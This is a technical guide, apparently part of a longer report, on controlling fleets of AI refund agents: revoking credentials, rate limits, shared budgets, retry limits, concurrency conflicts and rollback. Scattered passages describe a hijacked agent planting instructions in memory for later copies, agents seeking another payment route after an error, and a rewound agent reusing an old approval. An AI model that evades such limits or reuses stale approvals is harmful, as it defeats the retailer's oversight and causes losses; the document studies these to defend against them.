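OpenAI treats stopping an agent and revoking its authority as separate operations. If the retailer shuts down refund-agent-7, a helper may still hold a token the agent gave it, and the payment service may still process a refund it has already accepted. If the retailer cancels the agent's tokens but leaves it running, the agent may continue work that needs no new permission or find another credential.

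Cancelling a token also doesn't take effect immediately. Suppose each token lasts five minutes and the retailer suspends refund-agent-7 at 10:00. A token issued at 9:59 works until 10:04. If the payment helper exchanges it at 10:03, the new token works until 10:08. If the transfer helper then exchanges that one at 10:07, the last token works until 10:12. Jones and colleagues explain that this can happen because an exchange doesn't tightly link the new token to the old one, and cancelling one doesn't automatically cancel the other. The retailer can avoid the extra eight minutes by never letting a new token outlast the one it came from.

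The payment service can close the remaining gap by asking the token service before each refund whether the token is still active. Cancellation then works almost at once, but no refunds go out when the token service is down. The token service can also send a warning when it cancels a token, which adds less work to each refund but depends on the warning arriving. Shorter token lifetimes help too, but their benefit is limited because an agent could use up its whole hourly refund allowance in five minutes.

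When an agent misbehaves, the retailer should block new tokens, cancel the existing ones, stop the agent and its helpers, and then check which payments went through. It should also inspect anything the agent could write to. Thakker warns that a hijacked agent may have left instructions in its memory or a shared configuration file. The next copy would follow them under a new, valid identity.

### Standards in progress

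The document by Kasselman and colleagues is the IETF's main attempt to put these parts together for agents. It proposes no new protocols and mostly explains how to combine existing ones, such as SPIFFE and OAuth. In June 2026, according to IETF (2026) minutes, Yaron Sheffer wanted the working group on workload identity to adopt it but felt that it read like a "shopping list of standards" and left the relationship between workload identity and OAuth unclear. In July, another participant objected that it conflated definitions. Others supported it, including one of its co-authors from OpenAI. The working group has since adopted the draft, and a new version under the group's name had replaced it by 9 September. OpenAI's August guide still describes it as an individual draft. Adoption means that the group will work on the text, which could still change considerably before it becomes a standard,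 if it ever does.

NIST is at an earlier stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) mainly ask questions, such as whether an agent's identity should last for only one task and how to limit permissions when nobody can predict what an agent will need. They plan a practical guide with worked examples, which for now would cover only agents inside organisations, not those from untrusted outsiders. The paper drew over 600 formal responses during its comment period from 5 February to 2 April, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) has published a summary of the comments, but its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"), still lists a project description as a future step.

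SAGA, an architecture by Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025), manages contact between agents that belong to different people. Users register their agents with a central provider and set rules on which other agents may contact them. To contact another agent, an agent sends a request to the provider, which checks the rules and supplies a one-time key. The two agents use this key to set up a token that works for a limited time and number of requests. They can then communicate without going through the provider each time, although a change in the rules may not affect them until the token expires. Syros and colleagues tested SAGA with several models and with agents in different places, and found little extra delay and no loss in task performance. If the retailer let a courier's agent contact its refund agent, SAGA could control whether and for how long the two may communicate, but the refund agent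 would still have to judge whether the courier's claims were true.

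## Rate limits for each agent and for the whole group

A refund agent with its own name and a valid access token can still send too many requests or pay too many refunds. To prevent this with rate limits, the retailer has to decide what each limit counts and whether it applies to one agent or to all of them together.

### The token bucket

A common way to enforce a rate limit is the token bucket. Its tokens are only a count and have nothing to do with access tokens. The bucket holds at most b tokens and gains r tokens a minute until it is full. Each action uses up one token, and the payment service refuses any action that finds the bucket empty. At the start of any period the bucket holds at most b tokens, and over the next t minutes it gains at most rt more, so:

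actions in t minutes ≤ b + rt

The capacity b sets the largest burst, and r sets the long-run pace. A bucket that holds 40 tokens and refills at 40 an hour can let through 80 refunds in the first hour. At up to £100 each, those refunds could total £8,000, twice the amount you would calculate from r alone. A simple counter that allows 40 refunds an hour has a similar problem, because an agent could make 40 just before the hourly reset and 40 just after it.

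### What a limit can count

| Limit on | Mainly protects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per minute | Services, from floods of calls | One request may take far more work than another. |
| Simultaneous work | Connections and memory | Many quick actions can still pass one after another. |
| Money or records changed | The retailer's assets | Reads and failed requests still load the service. |
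| Model tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) | The bill for running the model | A very short message can order a large payment. |
| Helper agents created | Everything above, from multiplication | One agent can do a lot of harm alone. |

Google's *Handling Overload*, a chapter from its handbook on running large services, warns against measuring capacity in requests per second, because requests use different amounts of computing resources and a new software version can suddenly change those amounts. Google usually measures processor time instead, but that may not work for agents. In *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026), researchers replayed recorded agent runs at up to six a second and found that the bottleneck could be the processor, the disk or memory, depending on the task; for one set of coding tasks, it was the disk. The retailer therefore needs to load-test its own systems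 to learn which resource runs out first.

Simultaneous requests need their own limit because slow requests can pile up even when the number of requests per second stays within its limit. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* gives the example of a service that has 1,000 slots for work and receives 1,000 requests a second. Each request takes a tenth of a second, so about 100 slots are busy. Then 5% of the requests start to hang for 100 seconds each. Those alone would need 5,000 slots, and the service ends up failing about 80% of all requests.

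Helper agents can multiply quickly even when each agent starts only a few. If one agent starts three helpers, each of these starts three, and each of those starts three more, there are 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 agents. The limit should therefore cover all agents descended from the original task, taken together. OpenAI tells companies to check that both execution and delegation have enforceable limits, but suggests no numbers.

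### Sharing a service among forty agents

Suppose the orders database can sustain 1,000 requests a minute, and the retailer limits each of its 40 agents to 60. Every agent can stay within its limit while the group sends 2,400 a minute.

The retailer could cut each agent's limit to 25 requests a minute, so that the limits add up to the database's capacity of 1,000. But when only ten agents are busy, they can make only 250 requests a minute between them, and three-quarters of the capacity goes unused. Google deliberately sets quotas that add up to more than its capacity. In one of its examples, four products have quotas totaling 13,000 processors on a service with 10,000, because the products are unlikely to peak together.

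This is riskier for copies of one agent. A cancelled delivery round could bring in hundreds of complaints and set every copy working at once. Scheduled jobs can also coincide. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, in the Amazon Builders' Library, describes clients whose regular jobs lined up in the first seconds of each minute, or just after midnight.

A shared budget is a limit on all the agents' combined use. The retailer could put one token bucket in front of the database. The bucket would refill at 900 tokens a minute and hold only a few seconds' worth, leaving the other 100 requests a minute for staff. The program that keeps the count has to check and reduce it in a single step, or two agents could both take the last token.

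With only a shared budget, one busy agent could use all 900 requests a minute, so the retailer also needs a way to divide them. Suppose 30 agents each need 10 requests a minute and the other ten each need 100. An equal share would be 22.5 requests per agent. The first 30 need less than that, so they get their full 10 each, and the other ten split the remaining 600, or 60 each. If the retailer divides the budget by agent, though, an agent can get a larger share by starting helper agents. Dividing it by task, or by the person responsible for the task, avoids this.

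A queue can smooth a short burst but doesn't add capacity. If 2,400 requests arrive each minute and the database handles 1,000, the queue grows by 1,400 a minute. After ten minutes, a new request would wait 14 minutes. By then the agent that sent it has probably given up and sent another, so the database is processing requests that agents have already abandoned. Google recommends keeping queues short for steady traffic and rejecting requests early once the queues are full. It also gives each request a deadline, so that downstream services can drop the request once the deadline has passed.

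The capacity reserved for staff matters most during an overload, when someone has to look up what the agents are doing and stop them. If the stop command waits in the same queue as the agents' requests, it may arrive too late. Google sorts requests into four classes of importance and refuses the lowest classes first. When handling one request leads to another, the new request gets the same class as the first, which would keep a helper agent from raising its own priority. Uber tested a similar system on one of its services. At 6,000 requests a second without the system, delays reached 20 seconds. With it, the service dropped non-critical requests and answered the others much faster.

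### How much load agents create

Overload by agents caused the package-server outage at OpenAI on 4 July 2026, but there are still few measurements of the load that agents put on shared databases. In *Supporting Our AI Overlords*, Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 model 22 tasks that each required combining data from two databases. The model sent an average of 12.67 database queries per attempt, many of them just to find out what the tables contained. At that rate, 40 agents each starting two such tasks a minute would send about 1,014 queries a minute, slightly more than the retailer's database can take. The retailer's tasks may well be simpler, and 44 attempts by one model from 2025 are a weak basis for planning.

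The same work suggests ways to reduce load without refusing requests. When Liu and colleagues told the agent in advance which columns mattered, the average fell to 10.38 queries. In another test, a smaller model attempted each problem 50 times. Often less than 10–20% of the component steps in the resulting queries were distinct, so a database that reused earlier results could skip much of the work. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) similarly found that separate sessions repeatedly made the same tool requests in a day of traffic from three deployed applications.

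The largest of these measurements counts requests to the servers that run the models. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (2026) reports 11.7 million requests in 948,400 sessions over two weeks on a production platform, or about 12 per session. These figures don't show how much load the agents put on the databases behind their tools.

### From a limit to a maximum loss

The token bucket also gives an upper bound on what a faulty agent can cost. If v is the most that one refund can pay, and t is the time from the first bad refund until payments stop, then:

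greatest loss = (b + rt) × v

Suppose the refund agent can issue 20 refunds at once and then 10 a minute, each for up to £50. If staff take 30 minutes to stop it, the agent can issue 20 + 10 × 30 = 320 refunds and lose up to £16,000.

| Minutes until payments stop | Cap per refund | Greatest loss |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | £50 | £16,000 |
| 10 | £50 | £6,000 |
| 30 | £20 | £6,400 |
| 10 | £20 | £2,400 |
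| 0 | £50 | £1,000 |

Each minute of delay in stopping the agent can add as much as £500 to the loss, even after someone notices the problem. If the agent's access token stays valid for five minutes after staff cancel it, the maximum loss rises by £2,500. Faster detection can't bring the maximum loss below £1,000, because the burst may be over before any alarm goes off. A lower cap per refund reduces the maximum loss proportionally, but sends more legitimate refunds to a person for approval.

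Ten refund agents with the same fault could lose up to £160,000. A shared budget of, say, £5,000 a day for all automatic refunds would limit the day's loss to £5,000, even if nobody noticed the fault until the evening. This works only if the budget covers every way the agents can give away money. If an agent can also issue gift vouchers through another service, the retailer has to count those too.

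OpenAI recommends enforcing limits as close as possible to the effect they are meant to contain, which here means in the payment service. A counter in the agent's own harness doesn't count payments that reach the service some other way.

### Retries that multiply

When a call fails, several layers of software may each try again. Suppose the refund agent calls a payment tool, the tool calls the payment service, and the service calls a database. If each of the three makes three attempts, one refund can produce 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 calls to the database when it is least able to handle them. The Amazon Builders' Library gives a figure of 243 for five layers.

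Retries are harder to control in an agent than in ordinary software. A programmer can look up how many times the payment tool retries, but the model may also call the tool again after reading an error message. It may change a detail each time, so a program that counts identical requests would miss these retries. The engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) advises allowing two or three retries in total across all layers. The harness has to enforce this limit. If the lowest layer already makes three retries, the agent's loop should make none.

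A small overload can grow through retries alone. In Google's example, a server can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, which clients retry a second later on top of the next 10,100. The server then rejects 200, then 300, and may eventually crash. A drop in demand to 9,000 requests a second may not be enough for it to recover if rejecting requests uses much of its capacity.

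The usual remedy is backoff, in which the caller waits longer after each failure, for example one second, then two, four and eight, up to a maximum. If fifty agents fail together and all wait exactly two seconds, they will retry together, so each should add a random delay. With backoff alone, every agent keeps retrying at the slowest rate until the fault ends, so Amazon also limits the number of attempts. Google adds a retry budget under which at most 10% of a client's requests may be retries. In Google's worst case, three attempts per request nearly triple the traffic, but with the budget it rises by only about 10%. AWS's *Retry behavior* describes a token bucket for the same purpose, in which retries use up tokens and successful requests put them back.

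A payment request also needs an idempotency key, a label that makes repeated attempts take effect only once. Without one, repeating the request is unsafe because the first attempt may have gone through even though the response was lost.

A circuit breaker goes further and refuses all new calls to a service once the share of failed calls passes a threshold. After a pause it lets a few through as a test, and it resumes normal traffic if they succeed. Amazon's engineers are wary of circuit breakers because a system that switches between two modes is hard to test and may take longer to recover. They prefer to limit retries with a token bucket. An agent that meets an unexplained error may look for another way to pay, so the wording of the refusal matters too. Google's services return a specific error that means the caller should not retry, and the retailer's harness could end the task when it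 receives one.

### Knight Capital and the market-access rule

Stockbrokers had problems with fast automated systems that lacked a combined limit well before AI agents. On 1 August 2012, a program at the US broker Knight Capital sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settled order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes the incident. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

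The program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent these to exchanges. A technician had installed new code on only seven of its eight servers, and the eighth still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That function used to count how much of a customer's order had been filled and stop sending orders when it was complete, but a change in 2005 had disconnected the count. When 212 customer orders reached the eighth server, it kept buying and selling after they had been filled. In about 45 minutes, Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks and took on unwanted positions of roughly $3.5 billion in purchases and $3.15 billion in sales. It lost more than $460 million, or over $10 million a minute.

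The trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a limit on order size would probably not have stopped them. Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the account where the positions piled up, but had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. Staff watched the account on a screen that did not display the limits, sent no alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. They saw the positions growing but could not tell where they came from. Then they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which set off the old function there too.

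A rule against this was already in force. *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), usually called Rule 15c3-5, requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to reject orders that would exceed pre-set financial limits for each customer and for the broker as a whole. They must also reject orders that look like duplicates or are too large, either individually or combined over a short period. The broker must have direct and exclusive control of these checks. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) adds that a broker with separate control systems for different exchanges has to coordinate them, and should be ready to explain why it chose a given threshold.

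Most of this applies directly to the retailer. It needs a limit for each agent and one for the whole group, and the system should automatically refuse a payment over either limit before it is made. No agent should be able to raise these limits. The comparison is imperfect because Knight's program was conventional software with a single fault, and the SEC thought that a second technician checking the installation could have prevented the whole episode. The rule also didn't protect Knight, whose internal reviews had listed the firm's controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but hadn't considered what would happen if this program malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle, according to NYU Law's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

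### Honest bursts, starved agents and single disasters

Limits also delay legitimate work. If a courier loses a van and 500 customers are owed refunds, the bucket above allows 20 at once and the rest take another 48 minutes. The retailer can shorten the delay by raising b, which adds less to the greatest possible loss than raising r. If detection takes 30 minutes, one more refund in the burst adds £50 to that loss, while one more refund a minute adds £1,500. Staff could also raise the limit for an afternoon. A 48-minute wait hardly matters for refunds, but it could be serious for an agent that blocks stolen cards.

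Google's more basic criticism is that simple rate limits don't adjust to the state of the service. They reject requests even when the service has spare capacity, and may fail to stop a collapse that has already begun. A limit that tightens as the service slows down handles both cases better but is harder to test.

An attacker can use up a shared budget by sending hundreds of complaints that each require long searches, leaving other customers without service. Individual caps and reserved capacity limit the damage, but the service must still do work to refuse each request, and agents may keep asking after they are refused, as they did in Anthropic's queue experiment. Google therefore has the caller's software hold back requests once it has sent about twice as many as the service accepts. For agents, this check belongs in the harness, where the model can't switch it off.

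Rate limits don't prevent a single severe action. Any limit that lets an agent work allows at least one action, and one command can delete a database. OpenAI asks companies to identify the worst outcome an agent can cause before someone else has to make a decision. If that outcome is a £50,000 transfer or an erased table, the retailer needs to cap the size of a single action or require a second party's approval, however slowly the agent works.

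## Testing for conflicting changes and rolling them back

A rate limit counts refunds but doesn't detect conflicts between permitted ones. Such a conflict arose when two copies of the refund agent each answered a different message from the same customer. If she can still claim up to £100 on order 4471, the timing of a double refund could look like this.

| Time | Agent 7 | Agent 8 | Record shows | Paid out |
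|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Reads £100 | | £100 | £0 |
| 10:00:20 | | Reads £100 | £100 | £0 |
| 10:01:00 | Pays £60 | | £100 | £60 |
| 10:01:01 | Writes £40 | | £40 | £60 |
| 10:01:20 | | Pays £60 | £40 | £120 |
| 10:01:21 | | Writes £40 | £40 | £120 |

The customer has received £120, and the record shows she can claim another £40. Database engineers call this a lost update, because agent 8 has overwritten agent 7's update. A stale read can do similar damage without overwriting anything. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a conference paper on conflicts between agents, describes a coding agent that writes a program using a function from a shared file while another agent renames the function. Each agent has done its job properly, but the program no longer works.

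Programmers dealt with both faults long before AI agents, but agents leave much more time for them to occur. A model may take seconds or minutes between reading and writing, while a tool call takes milliseconds. If a second complaint arrives at a random moment in the hour after the first, the chance that it falls within the minute an agent takes is 1 in 60. For a conventional program that takes ten milliseconds, the chance is 1 in 360,000.

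### Locks, leases, version checks and idempotency keys

With a lock, agent 7 claims the record before reading it, and agent 8 has to wait. When agent 8 can read the record, it shows £40, which is too little for a £60 refund. The lock has to last from the read to the write. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) note in *Atomix* that locking each database call separately leaves a gap while the agent plans. In the table, agent 8 read the record during that gap.

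Long locks make other agents wait while the holder thinks. Two agents can also block each other permanently, for example if agent 7 has locked the order and needs the customer's account while agent 8 has locked the account and needs the order. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, add that agents read widely, for instance by searching a whole code repository, so they would lock far more than they change. The retailer can avoid most of this by letting the agent think without a lock, then having the database lock the record only for the few milliseconds it takes to reread the balance, check the amount and write the result.

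A crashed agent would keep an ordinary lock forever. A lease is a lock that expires, say after two minutes, so other agents can then work on the order. But an agent that stalls for three minutes may resume after another agent has taken over. To prevent conflicting writes, the database should number the leases and accept a write only under the latest number.

A version check protects the record without making any agent wait. The record carries a version number, say 12, and agent 7 asks the database to write £40 only if the version is still 12. The write succeeds and the version becomes 13, so agent 8's write, which also requires version 12, fails and agent 8 has to read the record again. But in the table agent 8 has already paid by then, so the customer still gets £120. The retailer also has to make each agent deduct the £60 first and send the payment only if the deduction succeeds.

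Now a crash between the deduction and the payment would leave the customer without her money. An outbox prevents this. In a single transaction, the database deducts £60 and stores an instruction to pay £60, so either both changes take effect or neither does. A separate program then sends the instruction to the payment service. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent system that combines an outbox with a last-moment check for outdated proposals.

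The sending program may crash after the payment goes out but before the program records it. It will then send the instruction again, so the instruction needs an idempotency key. The payment service stores the key with the result of the first attempt and returns that result if the same key arrives again. The key makes it safe to retry one £60 refund, but it would not have stopped agents 7 and 8 from each issuing a refund, because their requests had separate keys.

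The key also has to stay the same across attempts, so the model shouldn't generate it. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, had an agent send money through a simulated bank that used reference numbers to detect duplicates. In their example, the agent pays Bob $500 and then crashes on a malformed reply from another service. The framework restores the agent to a point before the payment, and the agent pays again with a new reference number. Bob gets $1,000, and both payments look legitimate in the bank's records. The duplicate payment occurred in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. If the outbox supplies the key, the model can't change it. The key shouldn't be just the order number, though, or the payment service would block a legitimate second refund on the same order.

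Some rules span several records. Suppose refunds and vouchers together must never exceed the price of an order. One agent sees no vouchers on a £100 order and refunds £60, while another sees no refunds and issues a £60 voucher. They write to different records, so both version checks pass. Engineers call this write skew. Many databases offer snapshot isolation, which shows each transaction the data as it stood at one moment. According to *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels*, snapshot isolation prevents lost updates but not write skew.

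To catch write skew, a check has to cover everything the agent relied on, including records it read but didn't change. *S-Bus* (2026) presents software that reconstructs what each agent has read and checks whether that information is still current. Its guarantees cover only the reads the software can observe, so a balance that one agent sent to another in a message might escape the check.

### Agents that keep undoing each other

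Two agents can each make valid changes based on current data and still work against each other. Suppose the refund agent marks an order "refunded" as soon as it sends the money. The reconciliation agent reopens any "refunded" order that it can't find on the payment statement, which runs a day late. The refund agent then marks the reopened order "refunded" again, and the cycle can repeat all night. Locks and version checks don't block these changes, because each agent reads the latest record before it writes. The agents' instructions conflict, as they did when Anthropic told three agents to convert one program into three languages.

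Telling the agents about each other's changes can keep such a loop going. Lyu and colleagues give the example of one agent that sets x to half of y and another that sets y to half of x. If x and y both start at 8 and the agents act together, both become 4. Each agent then learns that the other's value has changed and halves again, to 2, then 1, without end. Lyu and colleagues avoid this by numbering the agents before they start. Only the agent with the higher number is told about the other's changes and adapts to them. If the agent that sets x has the lower number, it sets x to 4 and stops, and the other sets y to 2, as if they had worked one after the other.

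It's probably simpler for the retailer to let only one kind of agent change the status and have the other report mismatches. A program can also freeze an order whose status has returned to an earlier value three times in an hour. This stops the loop, but someone responsible for both agents still has to decide when an order counts as refunded.

### Designing a conflict test

The retailer can look for conflicts before release by running the agents together on a copy of its systems. It first lists every record, file, queue and account that at least two agents use and at least one can change. Then it writes down the rules that must always hold:

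- Refunds and vouchers on an order never exceed its price.
- Every payment has exactly one approval, and no approval covers two payments.
- Once all work has finished, the orders database and the payment statement agree.

A program should check these rules against the data, because the agents' own reports can be wrong. Lyu and colleagues recorded a case on a live cluster, a group of machines running a set of services. A faulty update had put the wrong software version on several services. Agent A had to find and repair them, while agent B had to create a trial copy of one. Agent A listed the services before the copy existed, and agent B looked up the version before agent A repaired it. The copy therefore got the faulty version and kept it, but both agents reported success. They never wrote to the same object, so giving each agent its own area to write in would not have prevented the error.

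This case also suggests a more general test, which an overlapping run passes if its outcome matches what the agents would have produced by working one at a time, in some order. Database theorists call this property serializability. If agent A had gone first here, the copy would have had the right version. If agent B had gone first, agent A would have found the faulty copy and repaired it. The test can catch conflicts that the retailer's written rules don't cover.

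Conflicts are hard to test for because the agents' steps can overlap in so many ways. Two agents with five steps each have 10! / (5! × 5!) = 252 possible sequences, and three have 15! / (5! × 5! × 5!) = 756,756. At one minute per run, testing all the sequences for three agents would take about 17 months. Checking a mathematical model is faster, but the number of states also grows quickly as agents are added. An exhaustive check of a model of S-Bus with three agents covered 20,763,484 states, and the model had to be simplified for four agents.

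Most sequences differ only in ways that don't matter. Suppose each refund agent reads the complaint, reads the balance, gets approval, pays, and writes the new balance. Only the order of the balance reads and writes determines whether an update is lost. Those steps can be ordered in 6 ways for two agents and 90 ways for three. With two agents, the two orders in which one agent finishes before the other starts are safe. In the other four, both agents read the balance before either writes it, so one agent's update is lost. If the agents are copies of each other, swapping their names changes nothing, so three runs cover all six orders.

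When all five steps are counted, 240 of the 252 sequences lose the update. Almost any test with overlapping agents would therefore expose this fault, but a test that runs them one after another never would. Other faults appear in fewer sequences. The retailer can start with pairs of agents and try the dangerous patterns, such as a second agent changing a record after the first has read it but before the first pays. It can then pick other sequences at random. If 1% of sequences trigger a fault, 300 random ones have about a 95% chance of including at least one that does.

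A test program placed between the agents and their tools can force a particular sequence by holding each call and releasing the calls in the chosen order. Simple scripts can play the agents at first, so that thousands of runs take little compute. The retailer should then repeat a smaller number of runs with the real models, which may take different steps each time.

Tests also need failures. Mohammadi and colleagues injected five kinds, which the retailer could use as a template.

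| Injected fault | In the shop | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| The call fails before it has any effect | The payment service is down | A later attempt pays once, or the £60 goes back into the balance |
| The action succeeds but the reply gets lost | The £60 goes out and the caller sees an error | No second payment goes out |
| The undo fails | The courier's system rejects a cancellation | A person finds out |
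| The same request arrives twice | The network repeats a refund request | The payment service pays once |
| The call times out | Nobody knows whether the £60 went out | The caller checks with the payment service, or retries with the same key |

The tester should also stop an agent in each gap between its steps. Five steps have only four gaps, so this is practical even where testing every sequence isn't. After each run, the program should wait for all retries and queued payments to finish before checking the rules. A clean result applies only to the sequences tested, and only if the test database uses the same isolation settings as the real one.

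### Snapshots, logs and sagas

Some conflicts will still get through, so the retailer needs ways to undo them. A snapshot is a copy of the data at one moment. If the retailer takes one at 2 a.m. and an agent corrupts the orders at 3 p.m., restoring the snapshot discards 13 hours of work. A transaction log lists every change in order, so staff can restore the snapshot and replay the log up to 2:59 p.m. They lose only the changes made after that, good and bad. Versioned files, such as those in a code repository, let staff restore an old version of one file without changing the others.

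These methods restore data, but they can't reverse a payment or recall a parcel, so the retailer also needs compensating actions. Garcia-Molina and Salem originally proposed these in *Sagas* (1987) for long database transactions that tied up data other users needed. A saga splits a long transaction into short ones, each with an action that can offset it. The database guarantees that either all the short transactions complete or compensating ones amend what has been done.

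To send a replacement, for example, the retailer reserves an item, books a courier and emails the customer. If the booking fails, the system releases the item. If a later step fails, it works backwards, cancelling the courier and then releasing the item. Others can see the unfinished work in the meantime, so another customer may find the item out of stock and buy it elsewhere. Releasing the item doesn't recover the sale. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* therefore guarantees only a consistent state, which may differ from the one that would exist if the original transaction had never run.

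How far the retailer can go back depends on the action.

| Kind of action | Example | Way back | Approval by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Changing an order's status | Restore the old value | Rarely needed |
| Compensable | Booking a courier | Cancel and pay the fee | Above a set cost |
| Irreversible | Emailing a customer's address to a stranger | None | Before every such action |

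Refunds are hard to classify as compensable or irreversible, because the retailer can ask for the money back but the customer may refuse. Lyu and colleagues treat payments as irreversible. The retailer might treat a £20 refund as compensable, because it can absorb the loss, and a payment to a new bank account as irreversible.

Rollback is easier when irreversible steps come last. In an example from Mohammadi and colleagues, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then confirms the trip by email. The system makes the bookings at once because it can cancel them, but it holds the email until everything else has succeeded and no earlier conflicting work can still arrive. This requires each tool to be classified correctly. If a programmer labels the email tool as reversible, the email goes out immediately. A short delay can also turn an irreversible action into one that staff can cancel. If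 the payment service holds each refund for ten minutes, staff have that long to stop a bad batch.

Even a reversible action needs preparation, because the change may destroy the information needed to undo it. For example, a deleted database can't be restored unless its data was saved first. Tools in CoAgent therefore have three parts. The first saves whatever the undo will need, such as a copy of the tables, the second makes the change, and the third can reverse it.

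### Undoing a change that others have built on

Rollback is harder with several agents on a shared system because other agents may already have acted on a bad change. For example, an intake agent might misread a complaint and mark a parcel as lost when a neighbour has it, and three other agents might rely on that entry before anyone notices.

| Agent | What it read | What it changed | Effect outside the shop |
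|---|---|---|---|
| intake-2 | Complaint 88 | Order 4471, version 13: "lost" | None |
| refund-7 | Order 4471, version 13 | Balance, version 6: £40 | Paid £60 |
| reconciliation-1 | Order version 13, balance version 6 | Claims list, version 31 | Claimed £60 from the courier |
| intake-5 | Order 4471, version 13 | Message history, version 4 | Told the customer she may keep the parcel if it turns up |

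If staff correct only the order's status, the payment, the claim and the promise remain. A dependency record like this table lets them find all three. For every action, the record must list the exact versions the agent read and wrote, the approval it used, the effects outside the shop and how to reverse each one. Staff start from version 13 of the order, find every action that read it, and then find every action that read what those actions wrote.

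Not everything on that list has to be undone. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) proposes a procedure for agents that have relied on a false memory. It traces everything that may depend on the memory, keeps whatever has independent support and redoes only the rest. If the courier had separately confirmed the loss, the refund could stand even though the intake agent had misread the complaint.

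Gaps in the record are serious because staff would miss anything that depended on an unrecorded read. Too much detail also causes trouble, since an agent that listed all the day's orders would appear to depend on every one. CoAgent lets the affected agent judge whether a change matters to its plan, and the inexpensive model Lyu and colleagues used got this wrong in 5% of trials.

The retailer then has to choose between restoring everything and repairing forward, which means leaving the later work in place and correcting the bad changes with new actions. If 12 of the 4,000 changes since the last snapshot are bad and staff can identify them, repair is better. If thousands are bad, or nobody can tell which ones, a full restore is safer.

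However, a full restore can create new errors. It returns the database to its state before the refunds but doesn't recover the money already paid. The restored record shows that the customer can still claim £100, and a refund agent that relies on it will pay her again. Before any agent restarts, staff should compare the restored database with the payment service's statement and enter the refunds that went out.

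A restore can also revive old permissions. In another test by Zheng and colleagues, an employee gets a manager's approval to delete one customer's data, and the agent deletes it. The employee then rewinds the agent to the moment after the approval and tells it to delete another customer's data. The second deletion succeeded in both attempts when the approval service checked only that the approval was genuine, but failed when the service kept its own list of used approvals. That list, like the list of cancelled credentials, has to survive the rollback.

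### Undo systems built for agents

Several research groups have recently built undo functions for agents. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, describe one for long engineering tasks. Each time the model makes a decision, AgentRewind saves a checkpoint with two matching parts, the agent's context and the state of its files. If the agent concludes that it is stuck, it does the following:

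1. The agent looks through summaries of the checkpoints and chooses one.
2. It writes a note on what it has learned, such as an approach that failed.
3. AgentRewind reverts changed files, restores deleted ones and removes new ones.
4. It also returns the context to that point, adds the notes from all earlier attempts, and lets the agent continue. It doesn't run the earlier steps again.

In one test of AgentRewind, an agent had to repair a program library and then catalogue astronomical images, including six deliberately damaged files that it had to leave unchanged. The agent used the wrong setting and overwrote the damaged files. It then went back to the point just before the cataloguing, which kept the repairs and restored the original files. It noted what the wrong setting had done, and its second attempt succeeded. AgentRewind also raised success rates across the researchers' tasks, but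 each task involved only a single agent.

AgentRewind restores only files in the agent's own workspace, so it can't undo network requests or changes in outside services. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) also points out that AgentRewind relies mainly on the agent to notice that something is wrong and doesn't model whether the saved notes are still valid after a rollback. For example, a note that a setting overwrites files stays true, but a note that order 4471 has £40 left may not.

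*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends rollback to remote services. The agent makes all its calls to these services through a separate program. In the prototype, which works with databases, this program saves each row's old values in the same transaction that changes them. It refuses any call it could not undo. To roll back, it undoes the remote changes in reverse order and then restores the local files and running programs.

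Guo and colleagues assume that nobody else changes the remote data, which is often untrue of a shared system. Suppose agent 7 refunds £60 and lowers the balance from £100 to £40. Agent 8 then refunds £30 and lowers it to £10. If the system undoes agent 7's change by restoring the old value, the balance returns to £100 and agent 8's refund is erased, which is another lost update. A compensating action that adds £60 would give the correct balance of £70. For changes to shared data, the retailer should prefer compensating actions, or at least check that the record hasn't changed since the agent's update before restoring a saved value. Zheng and colleagues list a complaint from users of Cursor, a coding tool, that its undo function reverted the work of unrelated agents.

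The agent itself can retain traces of the abandoned work. In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) want every rollback record to link snapshots of the environment, the transcript and the agent's memory with any external effects that have already occurred. The record would also cover the model server's cache, which stores partial results from text the model has read. In an audit they cite, leftover cache data changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the request no longer contained the discarded text.

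### The restore drill

There is little research on how well such recoveries work. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory and state, found only 27 that offered any kind of rollback. None of the works it coded reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption or what it cost. The retailer therefore has to measure its own recovery, and it should settle four things beforehand.

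Anyone on duty may stop the agents, but a full restore needs two named staff, because it discards good work along with bad. No agent should have a credential that can start a restore.

The backups belong in a separate account that no agent can reach, directly or through the machines it runs on. The backup system should fetch the data itself, so that the database's credentials give no access to the copies. The storage should also block deletion of a backup for, say, 30 days, even by an administrator.

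The retailer has to decide how much data it can accept losing. At 10,000 refunds a week, it issues about 15 every 15 minutes on average, and staff could re-enter that many by hand from the payment statement. To lose no more than 15 minutes of data, the retailer has to copy the transaction log to the backup account at least that often.

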